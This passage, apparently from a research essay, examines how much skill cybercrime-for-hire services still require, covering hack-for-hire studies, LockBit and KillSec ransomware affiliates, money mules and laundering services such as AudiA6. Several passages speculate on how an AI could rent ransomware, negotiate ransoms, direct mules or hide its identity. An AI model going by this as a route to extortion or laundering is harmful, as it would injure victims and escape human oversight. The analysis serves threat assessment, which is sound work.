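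A retail customer may never use such a chat server. Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026) reports that security companies have linked another botnet, which used millions of television boxes, to a commercial proxy seller with a publicly traded parent. Customers of such a seller rent a connection much as they would any other internet service, and may not know whose device carries their traffic.

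A proxy gives an unskilled buyer only a route for his traffic. Synthient saw customers or operators use Kimwolf to try stolen passwords on email servers and popular websites, but someone had to supply the passwords. If one device stops working, the traffic can go through another, and the customer has no reason to care which household it passes through.

### Break-ins to order

Buying access to one particular person's email is different. Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019), in *Hack for Hire*, posed as customers and asked 27 services that advertised in Russian, English or Chinese to break into 34 Gmail accounts belonging to invented people. Each victim had a website, a spouse or colleague, and a mailbox filled with adapted emails from the energy company Enron. Each account also had two-factor authentication, so anyone logging in from a new device needed a code sent to the victim's phone.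 Google gave permission and monitored the accounts.

Ten of the services never replied. Nine replied but refused the job, some because they no longer attacked Gmail, despite their advertisements. Three were apparently frauds. The researchers placed 11 orders with the remaining five.

| Service and order | Advertised price (dollars) | Last price quoted or paid (dollars) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
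| A, first | 230 | 307 | Account opened |
| A, second | 230 | 230–307 | Failed |
| A, third | 460 | 460 | Account opened |
| B, first | 383 | 383 | Failed |
| B, second | 383 | 383 | Account opened |
| C, first | 92 | 100 | Password only |
| C, second | 92 | 92 | Failed |
| D, first | 77 | 184 | Failed |
| D, second | 77 | 184 | Failed |
| E, first | 123 | 383 | Account opened |
| E, second | 123 | 690 | Failed |

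The sellers made a visible attempt in nine of the 11 orders. One emailed the victim a program for controlling his computer, but the email went to spam. The others sent messages that claimed to come from Google, a bank, a government agency or someone the victim knew, and linked to a fake login page. They sent about ten messages per victim over up to 25 days. The better services collected the password and the phone code on their fake pages and used them immediately. They then downloaded the entire mailbox for the customer and deleted Google's warnings about the new login.

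Mirian and colleagues count five successes, but in one of these the seller delivered only a password, which could not open the account without the phone code. The seller asked for more money to get past this, took it and stopped replying. Excluding that case, three of the 27 services opened a total of four accounts.

Even these four successes depended on cooperative victims, because the researchers clicked on the links and typed in the codes. Google's records of real victims help to correct for this. Over seven months in 2018, the three services that had opened test accounts targeted at least 372 real ones. Google demanded a phone code in 68 per cent of cases, and the attackers supplied a valid one for 34 per cent of those accounts. In another 19 per cent of cases, Google asked only for the victim's phone number, which the attackers supplied about half the time. Together, these figures suggest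 that the attackers passed the check in roughly a third of cases, or somewhat more depending on how they did with the remaining forms of check. The true success rate was probably lower, since Google could not count people who received a message and never entered their password.

### The price of one success

If a customer has to pay for every attempt, the expected cost of a success is the price per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed:

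cost per success = price per attempt ÷ success rate

The last prices quoted in the 11 orders averaged about 312 dollars, counting the one price given as a range at its midpoint. Four of the 11 orders (36 per cent) opened an account. If every seller had demanded the full price in advance, the researchers would have paid about 860 dollars for each account opened (312 × 11 ÷ 4).

The services that made a real attempt did not charge for failures. The researchers paid $1,533 for the four opened accounts and $100 for the password, or about $410 per opened account. This excludes the extra money they gave the password's seller, what they paid to frauds, and deposits. Service A asked for half its price in advance. If every seller had done so and kept the money after a failure, the figure would have been about $630 per opened account.

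A customer who pays only on success doesn't pay for failed attempts, so the seller has to recover the cost of those failures from the orders that succeed. If each attempt costs the seller 100 dollars in time and materials and one in three succeeds, he must charge at least 300 dollars to break even. If better security cuts his success rate to one in six, he must charge at least 600 dollars or turn the work away. Actual prices did rise. Service A charged 123 dollars for a Gmail account at the start of 2017 and 384 dollars in October 2018. The researchers suspect that better security was one reason, along with a shrinking market that left fewer sales to cover fixed costs. One service also raised its price from 307 to 690 dollars when it discovered that the account required a phone code.

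The customer also has to put in effort as well as money. Counting the services that ignored or refused him, he would have had to place between eight and nine orders for each account broken into. Some sellers also wanted the victim's phone number or the names of people close to the victim, which a customer with no research skills might struggle to find.

### Cheap attacks and defended targets

All 15 booters sent traffic, while only 3 of 27 hacking services could open an account. This suggests that cheap, standard attacks are reliable and attacks on a chosen, defended target are not, but the comparison is unfair to the hackers. *Stress Testing the Booters* checked whether an attack arrived, not whether it would have put a real victim offline. By that standard the hackers did well too, since the five working services made an attempt in nine of their 11 orders. The booters tested were also well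 reviewed, whereas many of the hacking services that Mirian and colleagues approached turned out to be inactive or fraudulent.

These corrections shrink the difference but don't eliminate it. Google's records cover real orders carried out by services good enough to stay in business, and most of their victims' accounts probably weren't broken into. The prices are further evidence of a difference. In October 2018 the five services that had attempted a break-in advertised access to accounts at Russian email providers for 54 to 152 dollars. Two of the three that could get past Gmail's phone codes charged about 385 dollars for a Gmail account, and the third set its price only by negotiation. The services used much the same methods throughout, so the email provider's defences probably explain much of the gap.

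A target's defences seem to matter more to an attack's success than whether the buyer chose the target. Booter customers always choose their victims, and those who attacked school districts in Idaho and near Pittsburgh chose them as carefully as any buyer chooses a mailbox to hack. The attacks worked because the schools' networks could not absorb or filter the traffic. Buyers of hijacked computers get good results partly because they accept whichever machines are badly defended. They can ask for a thousand computers in Britain, but not for a particular British official's computer.

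Low prices also help, because a customer can pay for repeated attempts. If each booter attack had a one in ten chance of putting a certain server offline, and the attempts were independent, twenty attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^20). Together they would cost less than three dollars at the average price in the booters' records. Repetition helps less against a defended target, because the attempts are rarely independent. A filter that stops the first flood will probably stop the next nineteen, and a person who has recognised one false login page may be suspicious of the others.

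"Reliable" also needs some qualification for the cheap services. A botnet's customer loses computers as other customers crowd onto them, and a booter's customer gets a fraction of the advertised power for a few minutes at a time. That is enough to interrupt a game or send a burst of spam. None of these researchers measured whether a buyer could keep a particular server offline for a week or a hijacked computer under his control for a year.

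The evidence on break-ins is also incomplete because it comes from services that advertise to strangers. TechRepublic's *The business of hackers-for-hire threat actors* describes hacking companies that stay out of sight and sell only to a limited audience, sometimes through private investigators. These companies may well be better at attacking defended targets. But a customer without the right contacts would have to choose among the services Mirian and colleagues found, most of which never attempted the job.

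## How much skill does renting ransomware still demand?

A customer who rents ransomware gets the tools for an attack but usually has to carry it out. The supplier writes the program, keeps the keys that unlock the victim's files, and runs a leak site that names victims and publishes their stolen data if they do not pay. The customer, known as an affiliate, chooses an organisation, gets into its network, copies its data and starts the program. This takes more skill than renting a booter, a service that floods a target with traffic once the customer enters its address.

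*From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, reports that the affiliate normally keeps 80 per cent of the ransom and the supplier takes 20, although the split varies with the group and the size of the ransom. The affiliate's larger share suggests that people who can do the affiliate's work are harder to find than people who can do the supplier's.

### From registration to ransom

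Gray and colleagues studied LockBit, which began in 2019 and became one of the world's most active ransomware suppliers. After police took control of its systems in February 2024, its administrator opened a simpler website for affiliates. In May 2025 someone broke into that website and published its database, which covers 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025.

Joining LockBit took almost no technical work. A new affiliate was supposed to pay a $777 registration fee, though LockBit may have waived it for some. The affiliate then entered a few details about the target and received a version of the ransomware for the victim's type of computer. Half of the affiliates who received one did so within about seven hours of opening an account.

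If the program locked an organisation's files, it left a note with a link to a chat page that already contained a standard opening message. The affiliate then negotiated with the victim. A victim who doubted that the files could be recovered could send a few as a test. The affiliate passed these to the administrator, who returned them unlocked, often several hours later and sometimes the next day.

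Most suppliers collect the ransom themselves and pass on the affiliate's share, but LockBit's affiliates collected it and then sent the administrator his 20 per cent. He could trust them to pay because they had promised the victim a tool that unlocked all the files, which only he could supply, and he held it back until he received his cut. In Williamson's terms, withholding the tool was a safeguard.

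### Why suppliers prefer a share

A supplier could charge a flat fee, as booters do, and earn the same whether or not the attack worked, but LockBit would have earned far less that way. Gray and colleagues traced $9,449 in registration fees, compared with $466,143 in commissions on 18 ransoms. Even if every affiliate had paid to register, the fees would have totaled less than $57,000.

Giving the supplier a share of the ransom also has advantages for the affiliate. He cannot easily judge the program before he uses it, and a seller paid upfront would have little reason to keep it working. A supplier who is paid from the ransom shares the risk. But this doesn't guarantee good service. The British National Crime Agency's May 2024 statement, *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, describes many cases in which a victim paid, the unlocking tool failed, and neither LockBit nor the affiliate helped.

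The supplier's income also depends on its affiliates' skill. The security company Group-IB reports that one supplier's attacks became more effective, and its income rose, after it attracted experienced criminals from two well-known groups. An unskilled affiliate costs the supplier little, since another copy of the program is free, but he may attract the police or attack a victim the supplier would rather avoid. Any negotiation he starts also takes up the administrator's time.

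### KillSec

KillSec, a ransomware supplier that appeared in about 2024, offered terms that showed these incentives. Halcyon's *KillSec Offers RaaS Platform with DDoS and Data Stealer Tools for $250* describes a cheap service open to almost anyone. The security company said a person with "very basic network admin skills" could run an attack campaign with such a platform. According to another Halcyon page, affiliates kept 88 per cent of each ransom when the platform launched in June 2024.

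By January 2025 KillSec was openly recruiting "skilled pentesters", according to TechRadar's *Police take down dangerous KillSec ransomware gang*. Organisations pay pentesters, or penetration testers, to break into their networks and find weaknesses, but criminal recruiters use the word as a euphemism. Applicants needed either a reputation on a criminal forum or a deposit of 1,000 dollars, and KillSec took 20 per cent of each ransom. If both accounts are right, KillSec tightened its terms within months. It may have learned that novices brought in little money, or become well known enough to ask for more.

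The deposit is a weak test of skill, because anyone with 1,000 dollars can pay it. It probably deters time-wasters and gives the supplier something to keep if the affiliate misbehaves. As another check on affiliates, KillSec had a small core team that developed the program and approved each version before an affiliate could use it, according to Group-IB's account in Infosecurity Magazine.

Police from ten countries moved against KillSec on 30 September 2026, taking control of its leak site and five central servers and making three arrests. Europol, the European Union's police agency, linked the group to about 1,000 suspected attacks and had identified around 500 of them as successful, a number that may change as investigators examine the evidence, according to The Brussels Times. "Successful" here seems to mean that the group got into the victim's systems, whether or not the victim paid.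 Some victims paid, with ransoms of around 500,000 euros, according to Infobae's *Un acusado en Puerto Rico de ciberestafa es detenido en Reino Unido* (2026). A victim in Puerto Rico ignored a seven-day deadline, and the group published about 180 gigabytes of its data.

KillSec carried out five hundred break-ins in about two years, but it chose easy targets. It exploited software flaws and poorly secured access points, particularly to cloud storage. Most victims were small or medium-sized organisations, though TechRadar reports that size does not seem to have been the main criterion. Like the buyers of hijacked computers, KillSec's affiliates could attack whichever organisations had left themselves exposed.

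In some cases the group stole data and threatened to publish it without locking the victim's files. It also advertised stolen data for between 5,000 and 500,000 dollars. An affiliate who only stole data was renting storage, a leak site and a name that might frighten the victim, and hardly needed the ransomware program.

### A 16-year-old suspect

Spanish police arrested a 16-year-old Romanian national in Alicante on suspicion of being KillSec's administrator (Reddick, 2026, *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader*). The other two arrested, one in Britain and one in Romania, were over 20. Investigators also identified a suspected developer who had turned 18 in August and was still free, according to Vesti.bg's *Арестуваха един от най-страшните хакери в света*. No court has convicted any of them.

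The main suspect's age doesn't show that ransomware no longer takes much skill. Police suspect him of running the service, the work that affiliates pay to avoid, so we can learn little from his case about what a novice could do with rented tools. Age is also a poor measure of ability. Gulf News' *Police dismantle ransomware gang allegedly run by a 16-year-old* reports that investigators say the group used AI to help build its systems and find victims, so it is hard to know how much its members could do unaided.

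The suspect also worked with others. KillSec rented out its tools but still divided the work among several people, and authorities identified people acting as administrator, developer, negotiator and affiliate. *Authorities seize KillSec extortion group infrastructure, arrest 3 alleged members* (Kapko, 2026) reports that US prosecutors accuse the alleged negotiator of phoning at least one victim for KillSec.

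If the allegations are true, the case shows that someone can supply ransomware without an adult's legal standing. A 16-year-old would struggle to rent an office or open a business account. *16-year-old suspected leader of KillSec ransomware group arrested* (Markovic, 2026) reports that KillSec's members used aliases and encrypted messages. The suspect's partners and customers may therefore not have known his age. An AI that dealt with them in writing might be equally hard to identify, at least until someone asked to speak with it.

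### Affiliates who earned nothing

LockBit's records are a better guide to what customers achieve because they include customers who failed. Police obtained one set of records when they infiltrated the group, and another set leaked in 2025.

| Affiliates who | Up to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 194 | 75 |
| Built at least one attack | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
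| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Received a ransom | 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

"Built" means only that the affiliate had generated a copy of the program. About a quarter of affiliates in each period never did so, although it takes a few minutes and no technical knowledge. Some may have lost interest or joined another programme, and a few accounts may have belonged to researchers or police. The National Crime Agency says that up to 114 affiliates in the earlier period paid thousands to join and never made any money.

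Gray and colleagues describe a much steeper decline between the two periods, from a 54 per cent success rate to 11.5 per cent, but these figures measure different things. The first divides 80 affiliates who received a ransom by 148 who had built attacks. The second divides 18 victims who paid by 156 copies of the program aimed at companies. In the table, which uses the same measure for both periods, the share of affiliates who earned anything falls by about two thirds. Part of that fall may be because the later affiliates had at most a few months to collect a ransom before the leak.

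Skill probably explains some of the rest. The tools were still available and entry had become cheaper, but many experienced affiliates had left. Gray and colleagues think the low fee may have been meant to attract beginners. In a December 2024 advertisement, LockBit promised recruits that they could start within five minutes. The National Crime Agency had already noticed in May 2024 that the remaining attacks seemed to come from less sophisticated affiliates and to do less damage.

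Other things had changed besides the affiliates. Police had revealed that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim paid, which gave later victims less reason to pay. Governments had also imposed sanctions on its leader, so a company that sent him money risked breaking the law. Even a highly skilled affiliate would have faced these difficulties.

### Where the attacks failed

The leaked database also contains a rough record of how far each attack got. Affiliates generated 1,183 copies of the program, 156 of them aimed at identifiable companies. Gray and colleagues treat the other 87 per cent as failed attempts to infect someone, and conclude that a lack of technical skill held the operation back. This probably overstates the failures, because affiliates often made several copies for the same victim, to suit different computers, and some copies were only tests.

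The delays add a little support to their conclusion. Half of the copies that reached a victim did so more than 3.7 days after the affiliate made them, and the slowest took over three months. An affiliate could obtain the program in an afternoon, but getting it to a victim often took much longer. Some affiliates may also have been inside the network before making their copies, which would make the real delay even longer.

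After removing duplicates and tests, the researchers counted 118 victims. Affiliates demanded a ransom from 81 of them, and 18 paid. Some victims presumably had backups or did not believe that LockBit would keep its word, and affiliates can do little about either. They can try to choose victims who are likely to pay and can afford it, but that takes some knowledge of the victims' businesses.

The ransoms were also very unequal. One payment of about $2.1 million made up 86 per cent of the roughly $2.46 million total, and the other 17 averaged about $21,000.

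An affiliate who collects no ransom may still do a great deal of harm. The National Crime Agency treats negotiating with a victim as proof of an attack, so by its count 39 of the 114 unpaid affiliates had locked or stolen an organisation's data. A buyer who wanted only to disrupt a hospital would consider such attacks successful. By that standard, at least 61 per cent of the earlier affiliates and 47 per cent of the later ones succeeded. The true shares may be higher because some victims never reply.

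Those percentages describe people who chose to join a ransomware programme and, in the earlier period, paid a lot to do so. Many of them could probably already break into networks. A random sample of booter customers given the same accounts would surely have done much worse. Successful attacks were also concentrated among busy affiliates. One affiliate who attacked a children's hospital in December 2022 went on to build 127 attacks, negotiate 50 times and collect several ransoms, although LockBit had publicly claimed to have expelled him.

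### Buying a way in

The main thing a ransomware supplier doesn't provide is a way into the network, which initial access brokers sell. Halcyon describes these brokers as highly skilled specialists. They may sell a working password or a hidden program on one of the organisation's computers. Selling access lets them avoid the extortion, the part of the crime most likely to make the victim call the police.

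LockBit seems to have recorded where its affiliates got their access. The National Crime Agency released screenshots of LockBit's affiliate records, which include a field that Gray and colleagues think identified an infostealer (malware that collects saved passwords from an infected computer). The field was empty throughout the leaked database, so it is unclear how many of the later affiliates bought their access.

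The ransoms give some idea of how much they could have afforded to pay. Leaving out the one very large payment, the other 17 came to about $355,000, of which affiliates kept roughly $285,000 after LockBit's share. Spread over all 118 victims, that is:

285,000 ÷ 118 ≈ $2,400 per victim

An affiliate who paid more than this for each working access would, on average, have lost money even before other costs. He could afford to pay even less for each access he bought if some of his attacks failed. Including the large ransom raises the average to about $16,600 per victim, but only one affiliate collected that ransom. Access is therefore worth most to people who are already good at turning it into a ransom, and a novice could easily spend more on it than he earned from it.

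A buyer who isn't after money doesn't need to earn back the price of access, but he still has to use that access. An employee's password may open a mailbox but not the servers that hold the customer records, and those records may be backed up elsewhere. He has to find out what the organisation depends on and reach it before anyone notices him. Each network is different, so the broker can't supply standard instructions.

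Some suppliers now also sell help with the last stage, extracting the ransom. Sophos' *ransomware groups evolve affiliate models* describes one that works with affiliates who have already broken into a network. The supplier analyses the stolen data in detail and identifies what the affiliate could use to pressure the victim. An affiliate who also buys access from a broker is left with only the work inside the network.

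### Groups that employ their intruders

Some of the most damaging groups have kept that work in-house. Internal chats leaked in 2022 showed that Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, paid regular salaries to programmers, testers and people who broke into networks, and had managers supervising them. Chats leaked in 2025 from Black Basta, another large group, showed a leader directing specialists who worked for him. Both groups resembled firms with departments more than customers assembling an attack from separate purchases.

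Transaction cost economics would predict this for the middle of an attack. An intrusion can take weeks, and nobody knows at the start how much work it will need, so it is hard to agree a price with a stranger, who could also give up halfway or sell the access to a rival gang. An employee can hand a half-finished intrusion to a colleague, and the group can use what he learns about one network in the next. The gangs in the crypter market that advertised for full-time developers apparently reached a similar conclusion about disguising malware.

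Ransomware groups do not need salaried staff, however. LockBit relied on affiliates, and in *UK's NCA, U.S. DOJ, FBI and Europol Disrupt Lockbit Ransomware Group* (February 2024), the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs estimated that its administrators and affiliates had received more than 200 million dollars in bitcoin since 2022. The 80 affiliates who were ever paid would have brought in an average of about 2.5 million dollars each, including the supplier's cut, though the actual amounts probably varied widely. An affiliate programme can therefore make as much money as a firm with employees if it attracts enough people who already know how to break in.

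### The skills that remain

An affiliate who rents ransomware doesn't have to write the program, manage the keys or run a leak site. These tasks take programming skill and a lot of upkeep, but they are much the same for every victim, so one supplier can do them for a hundred affiliates. The affiliate still has to do the work that differs between victims, which includes picking an organisation, moving around inside its network and persuading someone there to pay.

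A rental would suit an AI that could already break into networks but had nowhere to store stolen data and no reputation to back up its threats. It might need the ransomware itself least, since KillSec extorted some victims without locking their files. An AI that could not break in would gain much less. It could buy access from a broker but would then need a skilled person to use it, and such people seemed scarce on the forum that Akyazi and colleagues studied.

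Negotiation may be the easiest of the remaining tasks for an AI, because most of it happens in a written chat. But a successful negotiation still leaves the affiliate with only cryptocurrency. LockBit's affiliates received the ransom in their own wallets, where investigators could trace it on a public ledger, and had to find their own way to turn it into money they could spend.

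## Can the handling of criminal money be hired out?

A thief who steals a bank password can order a transfer, but the bank may reverse it before he can spend the money. A ransomware affiliate doesn't have this problem, because nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. But the exchanges where he could trade his cryptocurrency for dollars check customers' identities and can freeze their accounts. Both criminals therefore want the money to pass through someone else's name before they spend it. On the marketplaces that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, buyers of many cash-out goods still had to extract the money themselves. Other businesses offer to handle the money from start to finish for a commission.

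### Why a stolen password is not enough

In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argued that emptying a bank account is much harder than it looks. They began with a US rule, Regulation E, which limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to 50 dollars if she reports it promptly. Many banks refund the full loss.

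Banks make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. If such transfers were irreversible and untraceable, a dishonest customer could move her savings to a second account of her own, blame a thief and collect a refund. For payments that banks cannot reverse, such as a Western Union transfer or a cashier's cheque, the customer has to appear in person, show identification and sign.

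The thief could open an account in a false name to receive the money. But US banks required a government identity document, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch, usually one with cameras. They also froze accounts quickly once stolen money arrived, so he would have needed many accounts.

Stealing small amounts doesn't solve the problem either. If *p* is the chance that someone detects any one transfer, a thief who takes 10,000 dollars in a thousand transfers of 10 dollars has an even chance of escaping notice only if

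(1 − *p*)^1000 ≥ 0.5

This requires *p* to be below 0.07 per cent.

A money mule gets round these obstacles because he already has an account and is willing to sign. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends 9,000 dollars from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps 900 as commission and forwards 8,100 by an irreversible method. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and takes the 9,000 back from the mule. The victim has lost nothing, and the mule has lost the 8,100 dollars that the thief gained. The researchers conclude that the thief has really robbed the mule, using the victim's money only to persuade him to send his own.

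In practice, the mule often has no money for the bank to recover. *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), an earlier paper by the same researchers, suggests that banks recover about 30 per cent of the loss from mules, a guess based on the recovery rate for fraudulent cheques. If that is right, banks bear more of the loss than mules do.

### Are mules the bottleneck?

Florêncio and Herley argue that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits this kind of crime. Researchers who watched one botnet saw it collect 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer. At one transfer per mule, the thieves would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use the passwords from this botnet alone. The network equipment company Cisco estimated in 2010 that stolen passwords might outnumber available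 mules by as much as 10,000 to one.

The researchers also noted that sellers offered banking passwords for 5 per cent or less of the money in the accounts. A seller who could easily empty an account would not give up 95 per cent of its value, so the scarce skill must be getting the money out. If this is right, making passwords harder to steal would do little to reduce fraud, because thieves already have more of them than they can use.

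However, the prices are weak evidence. They come from advertisements, and Florêncio and Herley stressed that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. In earlier work, they attributed the same low prices to the number of rippers in these markets, since a buyer who expects to be cheated will offer little even for a genuine password. They also named bank fraud detection as a possible bottleneck and limited their conclusions to US consumer accounts.

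Later figures suggest that criminals can recruit mules in large numbers. Investigators identified 18,351 mules and 324 recruiters during a police operation of less than three months in 2021, according to the European Banking Federation's *EMMA 7 press release* (2021). In a similar operation in 2023, they identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters (the federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*). British financial firms closed the accounts of 238,396 suspected mules in 2025, up from 184,935 in 2023, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Firms crack down on money mules but need to do more*. The regulator says part of the rise may reflect more customers and better detection.

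Willing recruits don't seem scarce either. In a survey by an Irish banking group, 37 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 said they would consider letting someone use their account for pay, according to The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026). Many of them would presumably refuse a real offer, but recruiters need only a small fraction to accept.

However, each theft may now use up several mules. The Financial Conduct Authority found that criminals usually cash out between the second and fifth account in a chain. If each account closed in 2025 had served only one theft, those accounts would have been enough for between 48,000 and 119,000 thefts. The real capacity was higher, because some accounts handled criminal money repeatedly before the banks noticed, and banks surely missed other mule accounts.

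These figures cover mules but not the thieves who couldn't find one, so they can't settle whether mules are still the bottleneck. They are evidence against a fixed limit on the supply of mules. A gang can recruit more, but it has to keep doing so because banks keep closing the mules' accounts.

### How recruiters find and pay mules

Recruiters find money mules through social media, messaging apps, fake job advertisements and personal contacts. In the Irish survey, 44 per cent of adults under 35 had been approached or knew someone who had, up from 24 per cent a year earlier. Irish police say recruiters most often target men, young people, newcomers to the country and people short of money, according to The Journal's *One in three young people would consider acting as a money mule*. British police say about six in ten mules are under 30, as Professional Security's *Rise in suspected mule accounts*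 reports, though in 2025 account closures rose fastest among people in their forties.

Some mules believe they have a real job, with a title such as "account manager" for a foreign firm. Others know roughly what they are doing but misjudge the consequences. In Ireland, 31 per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds did not know that money muling could give them a criminal record. According to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Poliisi*, Finnish police found recruiters falsely telling teenagers that minors do not have to repay a credit card company. The recruiters planned to buy cryptocurrency with cards in the teenagers' names and promised them part of the proceeds.

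Police and court reports describe mules' pay only vaguely, as a share of the money or an expensive gift. Florêncio and Herley's example gives a more useful figure of 10 per cent, although it describes American bank fraud of about 2010. At that rate, a mule who earns 900 dollars takes on a debt of 9,000 dollars.

Florêncio and Herley suggested that managing mules may be harder than stealing passwords. A mule who receives a large sum may keep it, and one who forwards large sums quickly attracts his bank's attention. The thief also has to use the mule before a victim complains, without knowing when that will happen.

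Much of this management can happen remotely. In October 2026, Latvian police detained a man born in 1959 who had collected cash from fraud victims and carried it to addresses that a criminal group gave him, some of them abroad. OGRENET's *Valsts policija oktobrī aizturējusi 11 “naudas mūļus” un kurjerus* (2026) reports that he had accepted what looked like a job with a foreign company, had never met his employer, and received all his instructions by phone through messaging apps. An AI that could hold a conversation might have given him the same instructions, but it would have faced the same risk that he would keep the cash or get caught.

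### AudiA6

A thief who doesn't want to recruit money mules can pay someone who already has them. AudiA6, a service that police closed on 10 June 2026, laundered cryptocurrency for customers. A customer contacted the service by private message and sent coins to its wallets. Within about an hour he received "cleaned" coins, less a commission of 3 to 10 per cent, according to Europol's statement *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline* (2026).

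The operators moved the money through thousands of accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges, which they had opened with stolen or bought identities. Investigators found more than 6,000 identity records linked to mule accounts. Many of these accounts were connected to Russian-speaking intermediaries whom the group had recruited to move the money. Customers did not need their own mules, exchange accounts or identity papers.

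Europol suspects AudiA6 of laundering more than 336 million euros between 2022 and 2025. US prosecutors counted deposits of about 10,333 bitcoin since the service began in 2021, worth about 389.7 million dollars at the time, according to *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026). The two totals may be compatible, since they cover different periods and currencies. The prosecutors quote an advertisement offering a fee of "up to five percent", so some customers may have paid more than the advertised price.

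Only 393 of those bitcoins, worth about 19.2 million dollars or 5 per cent of the total value, came directly from known criminal sources. Prosecutors say that more criminal money arrived indirectly, through other wallets, but don't give an amount. The headline figures cover all customer deposits, and the share that came from crime is uncertain. However, a service that openly advertised to people with "dirty" coins probably had few innocent customers.

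Some evidence suggests that AudiA6 delivered what it promised. *US DOJ Charges Two Alleged AudiA6 Operators Over $389M Crypto Laundering Network* (2026), a news article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, reports that undercover agents told the operators their coins came from ransomware, and that AudiA6 accepted the coins and returned the money less its commission. A handful of test purchases can't show how often ordinary customers got their money back. But AudiA6 had a good reason to pay them, because a commission of 3 to 10 per cent on Europol's total would have earned it between 10 and 34 million euros.

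In this case, a mule account at an exchange may have moved much more money than one at a bank. Dividing 336 million euros by 6,000 identity records gives 56,000 euros per record, whereas Krebs estimated that each bank mule was worth slightly less than 10,000 dollars to a gang. The comparison is rough, since investigators may not have found every record and the same coins may have passed through several accounts.

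Polish police arrested a Ukrainian helper in September 2025, and his devices led them to others in the operation, including the suspected administrators. The June arrests were made in Georgia, where police also seized more than 80 vehicles but froze or seized less than 800,000 euros in cryptocurrency. Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026) describes the two men as alleged administrators, and the American case against them began with a criminal complaint, which is only an accusation.

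### Guarantee markets

AudiA6's customers had to trust it with their coins for an hour. Chinese-language "guarantee" markets, which operate mostly on the messaging app Telegram, reduce the risk of trusting a seller by holding payments in escrow and publishing reviews. The sellers launder the money, not the markets themselves, according to a 2026 study by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, republished by Asia Times. These sellers include brokers who rent people's bank accounts and groups known as "motorcades" that move money through networks of mules.

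Huione Guarantee was the largest of the closed markets, with more than 27 billion dollars in transactions. It shut down in May 2025, after Telegram removed its public channels, and told its merchants to move to another market, Tudou Guarantee. Huione had prepared for this by buying 30 per cent of Tudou five months earlier, according to American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down*. By June, Tudou had more than doubled its users and matched Huione's transaction volume, according to research by the analysis company Elliptic reported in Batycka's *Crypto darknet markets surge on Telegram after Huione Guarantee shutdown*. Activity also increased across more than 30 other markets.

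Tudou closed in January 2026, after processing more than 12 billion dollars. Elliptic links the closure to British and American sanctions on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate accused of running scam compounds with forced labour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*. Cambodian and Chinese authorities had arrested the group's chairman that month. Tudou's operators refunded about 130 million dollars to merchants whose deposits they could have kept, according to TodayOnChain's summary of a news report.

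*The Tudou Succession*, by the security company Flare, found that three rival markets then claimed to have acquired Tudou, but that much of its trade went to a fourth that was already running. In *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026), Elliptic's chief scientist, Tom Robinson, told The Hacker News that about as many markets were operating as before, and that Telegram had stopped taking action against them after it shut Huione. Most sellers advertise on several markets at once, so they can keep their customers if one closes.

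### How much money the networks move

Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of this through nearly 1,800 active wallets. These totals do not include the guarantee markets' own transactions.

TRM Labs puts the Chinese-language networks' volume at more than 100 billion dollars, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets*. That is six times Chainalysis's figure. The two companies presumably disagree about which wallets belong to launderers. Chainalysis calls its figure a lower bound because it covers only services the company has identified. Court cases involve smaller sums. The US Department of Justice, for example, charged two alleged members of a Chinese network with laundering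 43 million dollars from investment fraud.

Tom Keatinge, a financial crime researcher quoted by Chainalysis, attributes the networks' growth to China's limits on taking money out of the country. Wealthy people who want to avoid the limits need money abroad, and Western criminals have money there that they want to exchange. A launderer who serves both groups can match them, and may be able to charge each less as a result.

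Some services openly sell stolen cryptocurrency at 10 to 20 per cent below the normal price, to compensate the buyer for the risk that someone will freeze it. These services have automated much of the work. In late 2025 they cleared very large transfers in 1.6 minutes on average, and as a group they took 236 days to process their first billion dollars, compared with 1,277 days for money mule services. Mule work is still mostly manual, because a recruited person has to move each payment through their own account. One network warned that same-day jobs depended on which mules were available, and charged about 4,220 dollars extra for long-distance trips. The bottleneck that Florêncio and Herley described seems to persist in this part of the trade, even though the supply of mules has grown.

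### What a thief keeps of 100,000 dollars

Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from the bank accounts of organisations, most of them small businesses. Banks blocked or reversed between 68 and 100 per cent of the money in each theft, and about 80 per cent of the 5 million dollars stolen overall.

The thief doesn't necessarily lose all of that 80 per cent. If a bank stops the money before the mule forwards it, the thief gets none of it. But if the bank takes it from the mule afterwards, the thief has already been paid. In the worst case for him, the banks stopped all 80,000 dollars before the mules forwarded it, and he received the other 20,000 less the mules' 10 per cent, or 18,000.

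Alternatively, the banks may have recovered 30 per cent of the money that reached the thief's mules too late to stop. The missing 20,000 dollars would then be the remaining 70 per cent of what got through:

20,000 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 28,600

After the mules' commission, the thief would have about 25,700 dollars. If he had also bought the passwords for 5 per cent of the balances, he would keep about 5,000 dollars less in either case.

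A thief who starts with 100,000 dollars in cryptocurrency does much better, because no bank can reverse the payment.

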